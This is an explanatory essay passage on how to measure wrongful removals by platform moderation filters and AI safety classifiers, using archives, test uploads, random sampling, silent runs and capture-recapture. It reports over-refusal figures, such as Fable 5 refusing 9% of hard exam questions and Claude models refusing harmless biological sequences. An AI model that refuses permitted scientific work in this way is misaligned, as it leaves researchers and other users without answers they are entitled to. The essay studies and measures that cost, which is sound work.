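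Loss rates for other material also provide a useful comparison. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) found that 84% of tweets spreading misinformation about the war in Ukraine were still available more than a year later. The missing 16% is not far above the 12% missing from the Syrian Archive's collection of tweets. If the two collections were of similar age, Twitter would have lost human rights documentation almost as fast as misinformation. Their ages probably differ, so the comparison is little more than a reason to investigate.

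Some platforms return a code that helps to show why a post is missing. *PoliTok-DE* (2025) used TikTok's codes to sort the missing posts in a set of 743,588 about Germany's 2025 federal election. It attributed the loss of 13.0% of all the posts to the platform, while TikTok reports removing 0.7% to 0.9% of videos each quarter. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 13.0% includes posts that were age-restricted, blocked in one region or still under review, and because political posts are not typical of TikTok. In the earlier scan by *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, about 7% of videos were unavailable because of a review and only 1.18% because they had failed one.

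None of this shows whether a removal was wrong, but an archive is unusually well placed to find out because it has the missing videos. Its staff could draw a random sample and judge each video against YouTube's rules.

An archive can't count videos that were removed before it could save them. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos for rule violations of any kind, and its automated systems had flagged 93% of them. Half of those flagged videos came down before anyone had watched them. Most were probably spam, but any war footage among them would be missing from the table. The Syrian Archive could not run its check on Facebook because the company restricted outside researchers' access to the interface that such a script needs.

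### What happened when YouTube relied on machines

On 16 March 2020, YouTube announced that it would start removing some content without human review because of the pandemic. The change resembled a natural experiment, since the classifier kept running but some videos no longer had a reviewer who might correct its mistakes. If reviewers had been catching many mistakes, removals of Syrian footage should have increased.

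More Syrian human rights videos did disappear. Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the Syrian Archive, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that takedowns had "roughly doubled" since the start of the year, from 13% to 20%. But 20% is only about one and a half times 13%. The percentages are probably the share of the whole collection that was missing at each date, since the June count was 21%.

On that reading, the change was much larger than Deutch's words suggest. At the collection's June size, 13% is about 227,000 videos and 20% is about 350,000, so about 120,000 disappeared in roughly five months. Al Jaloud and colleagues had counted about 206,000 missing in May 2019, so only about 21,000 more disappeared in the seven months before January. Monthly losses would have risen from around 3,000 to more than 24,000. The estimate is rough because the collection may have grown over that period.

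YouTube accepted that its automated systems were making more mistakes. It wrote in its transparency report, quoted in an AFP story published by TRT World, that "we are removing more content that may not be violative of our policies". So there is little doubt that wrongful removals increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain for several reasons.

Deutch's figures start in January, but the new policy began in mid-March. The archive's script runs monthly, so its records should show whether the losses jumped in March or earlier. A single channel could also account for much of the rise. When YouTube closed the Shaam News Network's channel in 2017, nearly 400,000 videos disappeared, more than three times the increase in early 2020. Counting the affected channels as well as the videos would show whether the losses were spread across many uploaders or concentrated in one.

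YouTube may have changed its classifier or its rules in the same months. Uploaders may have hidden videos themselves, particularly in Idlib, where fighting was heavy that winter. With fewer staff to handle appeals, wrongly removed videos may also have stayed offline longer, so a monthly check would have found more missing even if the classifier removed no more than before. That delay would still be a result of losing human reviewers, but hiring people to check the classifier's flags would not fix it.

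A comparison group would help with most of these. If YouTube had published which categories still went to reviewers, the archive could have compared losses in those categories with losses in the automated ones. The Yemeni Archive's figures for January would also help, because a rise confined to Syria would suggest a cause other than the company-wide policy.

### Uploading a test video

An outsider can test a filter without waiting for an accident, by uploading something and seeing whether the platform removes it. Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist, filmed the bodies of at least 17 civilians near Kyiv who had been shot by Russian troops while trying to flee. After Facebook and Instagram removed his videos, the BBC posted four of them to Instagram and YouTube from dummy accounts.

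Instagram took down three of the videos the BBC posted within a minute. YouTube first restricted the same three to adults, then removed them ten minutes later. When the BBC tried to post them again, they would not upload. Its appeal, which argued that the videos contained evidence of war crimes, failed.

Both companies say that graphic war footage can stay up, behind an age restriction, when it serves the public interest. The test is good evidence that this exemption could fail completely for an unknown uploader, but poor evidence of how often it does. With three removals out of four, the true removal rate for similar videos could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The videos were also not a random sample, because the BBC tested them after platforms had already removed this man's footage. The failed second uploads don't count as new trials, because a platform may have recognised files it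 had just deleted.

The dummy accounts may have mattered too, because some filters treat new accounts as suspicious. A larger trial could separate the two explanations by posting each video twice, once from a new account and once from an established one. It could vary the caption or its language in the same way. With 400 varied videos and a removal rate of 75%, the margin of error would shrink to about four percentage points.

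Few organisations could run such a trial responsibly. It would break most platforms' rules on fake accounts, and any video that got past the filter would show real people's bodies to strangers. Testers who uploaded actual terrorist propaganda might also be committing a crime.

### Asking questions known to be harmless

Testing an AI classifier raises fewer of these problems, because harmless questions don't shock anyone. The anonymous tester who sent Fable 5 the 120 exam questions needed only an account and a script, but the hard part is choosing the questions.

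Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's 2025 classifiers on two sets of chemistry questions. The false positive rate was 1.50% on MMLU's exam questions and 26.05% on GPQA's specialist questions. The rate on specialist questions generally fell with larger classifiers that were equally resistant to attacks, which suggests the smaller ones had trouble understanding the questions.

Setting safeguards to block the same share of one collection of harmless text can hide differences in how often they block other harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues set a linear probe and two separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, yet the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards set to block 1% of one harmless collection blocked a different share of another.

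Tests of a model's ability can incidentally reveal wrongful blocks. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, and still achieved the highest score recorded up to then. On other tests, it ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. The difference between the scores under these two methods roughly measures how much performance a user loses to the filter if their software has no fallback.

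How a tester counts refusals matters even more when the test includes dangerous material. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 76% and 7%. The study's main method leaves refusals out, which removes a different share of each group. Counting every refusal as a catch instead changes the share of toxins that a model seems to catch by a factor of ten. A measure of over-blocking should include refusals of harmless sequences, because the scientist who submitted the sequence has not received an answer.

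Test results also become less reliable over time, because the developer can change the classifier without changing the model's name and can train on questions that testers have published. Combining the rates for separate subjects into an overall rate also requires knowing how often users ask about each subject. An outside tester can measure what share of virology questions the filter blocks, but only the developer knows how many it receives.

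### Checking a random sample of blocks

The operator can sample from what it actually blocked, which avoids having to choose test questions. Suppose a platform removed one million videos last quarter. Reviewers carefully watch a random sample of 2,000 and find 60 that should have stayed up. That is 3%, so about 30,000 of the million removals were wrong.

The margin of error comes from the formula for a proportion:

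1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0075.

If a platform removes a million videos and reviewers find that 3% of a random sample of 2,000 were removed wrongly, the margin of error is about 0.75 percentage points, or 7,500 videos. The platform can then be fairly confident that it wrongly removed between 22,500 and 37,500. At three minutes per video, reviewing the sample would take 100 hours. The precision hardly depends on how many videos the platform removed, so a sample of 2,000 would estimate the percentage just as well for 100 million removals.

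The 3% is the share of removals that were wrong, which is one minus precision. To calculate the false positive rate, the platform also needs an estimate of how many legitimate videos it left up. If it left up 99 million, the rate would be about 0.03%.

Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the estimate. In the example, 1,940 of the sampled videos broke the rules. If reviewers mistook 1% of these for legitimate videos, they would wrongly add about 19 errors to the 60 real ones, raising the estimate by almost a third. Two people should therefore judge each video independently. They should also see some videos that the filter allowed, without being told which ones, because reviewers who know that the filter blocked every video may defer to it.

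A single sample will also include too few removals from small groups to reveal problems. If 1% of the removals were of Kurdish videos and a fifth of those were wrong, the sample of 2,000 would include about 20 Kurdish videos and four errors. A separate sample of 500 Kurdish removals would measure their error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

Outsiders have done a version of this on Bluesky, a social network that attaches warning labels to posts. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers reviewed 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with the label on 83.7% of them, so they considered about one label in six wrong. They also read 1,000 random posts, judged 4.5 times as many harmful as Bluesky had, and estimated that the service labelled 22% of harmful posts. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgments, and other standards are possible. Outsiders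 can repeat the exercise on removed material only if the platform kept it and grants them access. When BBC News asked TikTok, Google, Meta and Twitter about this for *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?*, TikTok sent its policies on protecting users but did not answer the questions.

An AI developer that samples conversations at random will read some that users thought were private. Software can remove names first, and a separate model can handle the obvious cases so that people read fewer conversations. The sample would exclude customers whose contracts forbid the developer to store their requests, and these may include the hospitals and law firms most likely to trigger the filter.

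### Letting flagged items through

All of these checks take place after the filter has blocked an item. An operator can learn more by letting the item through and seeing what the user does next.

A silent run, or shadow deployment, lets everything through. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a run of a monitor for an AI agent that gathers material from many sources. One rule checked for repeated boilerplate, a possible sign of fabricated text. On the first day, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten of the sources shared, and the same false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule within hours, before it could affect anything, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

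Those 26 days without an alarm are encouraging only about false positives. A monitor that had stopped working would also have raised no alarms, so the developers reran their test cases after the repair. The monitor still caught all six faults and raised no alarm on the four fault-free examples.

Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate comes from a month-long silent run, in which the system flagged exchanges without blocking them. The run would have been an ideal source for a random sample, because the flagged exchanges were complete and their users had not reacted to a block. Cunningham and colleagues report how much the system flagged, but not what share of the flags were wrong.

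A silent run has two weaknesses. Attackers don't adapt to a filter that never stops them, so the run is a poor guide to how many harmful requests will get past the filter once it starts blocking. The run also leaves users unprotected unless an older filter stays on. But the model never answers the requests that the older filter blocks, so the new classifier has no answers to score for them, and part of the selective labels problem returns.

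Once the filter starts blocking, the operator can still estimate how often it is wrong by letting a small random share of flagged items through. Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 low-risk requests a month, such as questions about debugging, and the developer lets 1,000 of them through at random. If 950 turn out to be harmless, 95,000 of the flags were probably wrong, give or take 1,350.

The lottery also allows a fair comparison of blocked and released users, because chance alone decided who got an answer. If 30% of blocked users did not return that month, compared with 22% of released users, the block drove away about eight in every hundred blocked users, a loss that counts of appeals or fallbacks could not reveal.

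When the developer releases flagged requests at random, it has to draw once per account rather than once per request. Otherwise an attacker could resubmit the same request until it got through. The developer should also exclude anything that might contribute to a catastrophe. Releasing 1% of flagged requests about altering viruses would be reckless, however much the developer learned from it. A platform can limit the risk by publishing a flagged video but restricting how many people see it.

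Differences between human decision-makers can sometimes substitute for a randomized experiment. If flagged videos are assigned to reviewers at random, the extra videos that a more lenient reviewer releases show what would have happened if similar videos blocked by stricter reviewers had been released. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* traces such methods to Lakkaraju and colleagues. They don't work when one classifier makes every decision, because there is no more lenient decision-maker to compare it with. The study instead relies on doctors' guesses about which of its cardiac patients would have recovered, and treats those guesses as imperfect. A developer could do the same with dangerous biology by asking several virologists what a blocked answer would have enabled, and could also learn from their disagreements.

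### Estimating errors on nobody's list

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in the next catch carry marks. Statisticians have adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to count deaths in wars, and researchers could also use it to estimate wrongful removals.

Suppose successful appeals identify 400 wrongful removals, an archive's review identifies 300, and 60 are on both lists. The archive found 60 of the 400 known from appeals, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all wrongful removals, the total is 300 divided by 0.15, or 2,000. The two lists contain 640 different removals, so about 1,360 would be on neither.

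The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an error no more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true of wrongful removals. A well-known channel has staff who appeal and archivists who follow it closely, while an individual with a few hundred views may have neither. In the invented example below, the true number of errors is 10,000.

| Uploader | Wrongful removals | Found through appeals | Found by the archive | On both lists |
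|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known channels | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Individuals | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 590 | 251 |

Using only the totals, the method gives 590 × 590 / 251, or about 1,390 errors, and misses more than 8,600. The two lists overlap heavily because both concentrate on famous channels, so the formula overestimates how much of the total they cover. The estimate would instead be too high if archivists looked for people who could not appeal, because the lists would then hardly overlap.

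Estimating each group separately helps in principle. For the well-known channels, it gives exactly 1,000. For the individuals, it gives 8,100, but that figure rests on a single video that happened to be on both lists. With two such videos the estimate would halve, and with none there would be no estimate. A third list, perhaps from a survey, would let researchers test whether the first two are related. Adding lists cannot reveal errors that none of them could contain, such as when a filter blocks a video during upload and the owner tells nobody.

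Someone also has to match the lists by identifying which appeals and archived files concern the same video. Comparing the videos' digital fingerprints would do this without exchanging names. That matters when a combined list of people who film atrocities would be valuable to the government they are filming.

### From errors to harm

In a total of 30,000 wrongful removals, a holiday video counts the same as the only footage of a massacre. Random sampling is also bad at finding the rare losses that matter most. If one wrongful removal in 1,000 hid a unique piece of evidence, there would be 30 such cases among the 30,000, but the 60 errors in the platform's sample would have only about a 6% chance of including one. Complaints and news reports are more useful here because they can show how serious an error can be, although they can't show how common it is.

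Imad, who owned a pharmacy in Aleppo, told the BBC about one such loss. A government barrel bomb landed near his shop in 2013, and local television crews filmed the aftermath. Years later he applied for asylum in the European Union and had to provide documents showing that he had been there. He searched online and found that a video had been deleted, which he noticed only because he knew what to look for. Bombing raids had destroyed the journalists' own recordings, but Mnemonic had three videos of the attack.

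To find people who gave up on a model after its filter blocked them, a developer could survey a random sample of former users, asking what they last tried to do, what happened and how they did the work instead. It should also ask the same questions of former users the filter never blocked, because people leave for many reasons and may blame the filter when they left over price. The survey would still miss people who never signed up because colleagues had told them the model was useless for biology.

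Usage logs can show that people abandon tasks after a block, but not whether they gave up or quickly got an answer from another chatbot. Comparing requests just above and just below the blocking threshold can help isolate the block's effect. If a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.95, a request that scored 0.951 is almost the same as one that scored 0.949. If users whose requests score just above the threshold drop their tasks more often than those just below it, the block is probably the reason. This comparison doesn't require a lottery or letting any extra requests through. However, it measures only the effect on borderline requests, so researchers can learn little from it about a school biology question that scored 0.99 by mistake.

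Delayed research takes the longest to measure. A developer could follow 200 laboratories that applied for verified access and compare those it approved in the first week with those that waited two months for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a backlog. After a year, it could ask how many experiments each group had finished. The number would vary so much between laboratories that the comparison would detect only a large effect. The developer still couldn't tell at the time how much a delay harmed patients, because a month's delay to a drug that eventually fails does not harm them, and nobody can yet say which drugs will succeed.

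### What developers publish and what limits them

Anthropic's published results come mainly from test sets and silent running. It has also compared refusals on Claude.ai with and without its 2025 classifiers, and stressed that the increase of 0.38 percentage points, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. That is weak reassurance, because a sample of that size can easily be too small to distinguish such an increase from chance. For Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic reported that fallbacks fell but did not publish a false positive rate. OpenAI and Google have mostly reported improvements over their own earlier models.

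A company may have measured more than it discloses. *SIRF* (2026) describes a model that rechecks users flagged by an online service's older filter. The model lifts restrictions on enough legitimate users to offset about 20% of the older filter's false positives. The paper withholds absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for "compliance" reasons, so readers can't tell how many people the service still restricts by mistake.

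Security justifies some of this secrecy. Exact thresholds, or miss rates for particular kinds of weapon, could show an attacker which requests are likely to get through. But the share of school biology blocks that were mistakes would help an attacker little, and attackers can already learn what the filter stops by sending it questions. An outside auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement could check the sensitive figures and publish only the broad ones.

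Privacy rules can also destroy evidence of moderation mistakes. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete data they have already collected when the original posts disappear. This protects people who took down a post out of fear, but it also prevents researchers who follow the rules from examining posts that moderation removed. A narrower rule could let researchers keep a count of removals, with the date and stated reason for each, while deleting the posts themselves. They could then measure how much disappears, though they would still need the platform's help to judge whether the removals were justified.
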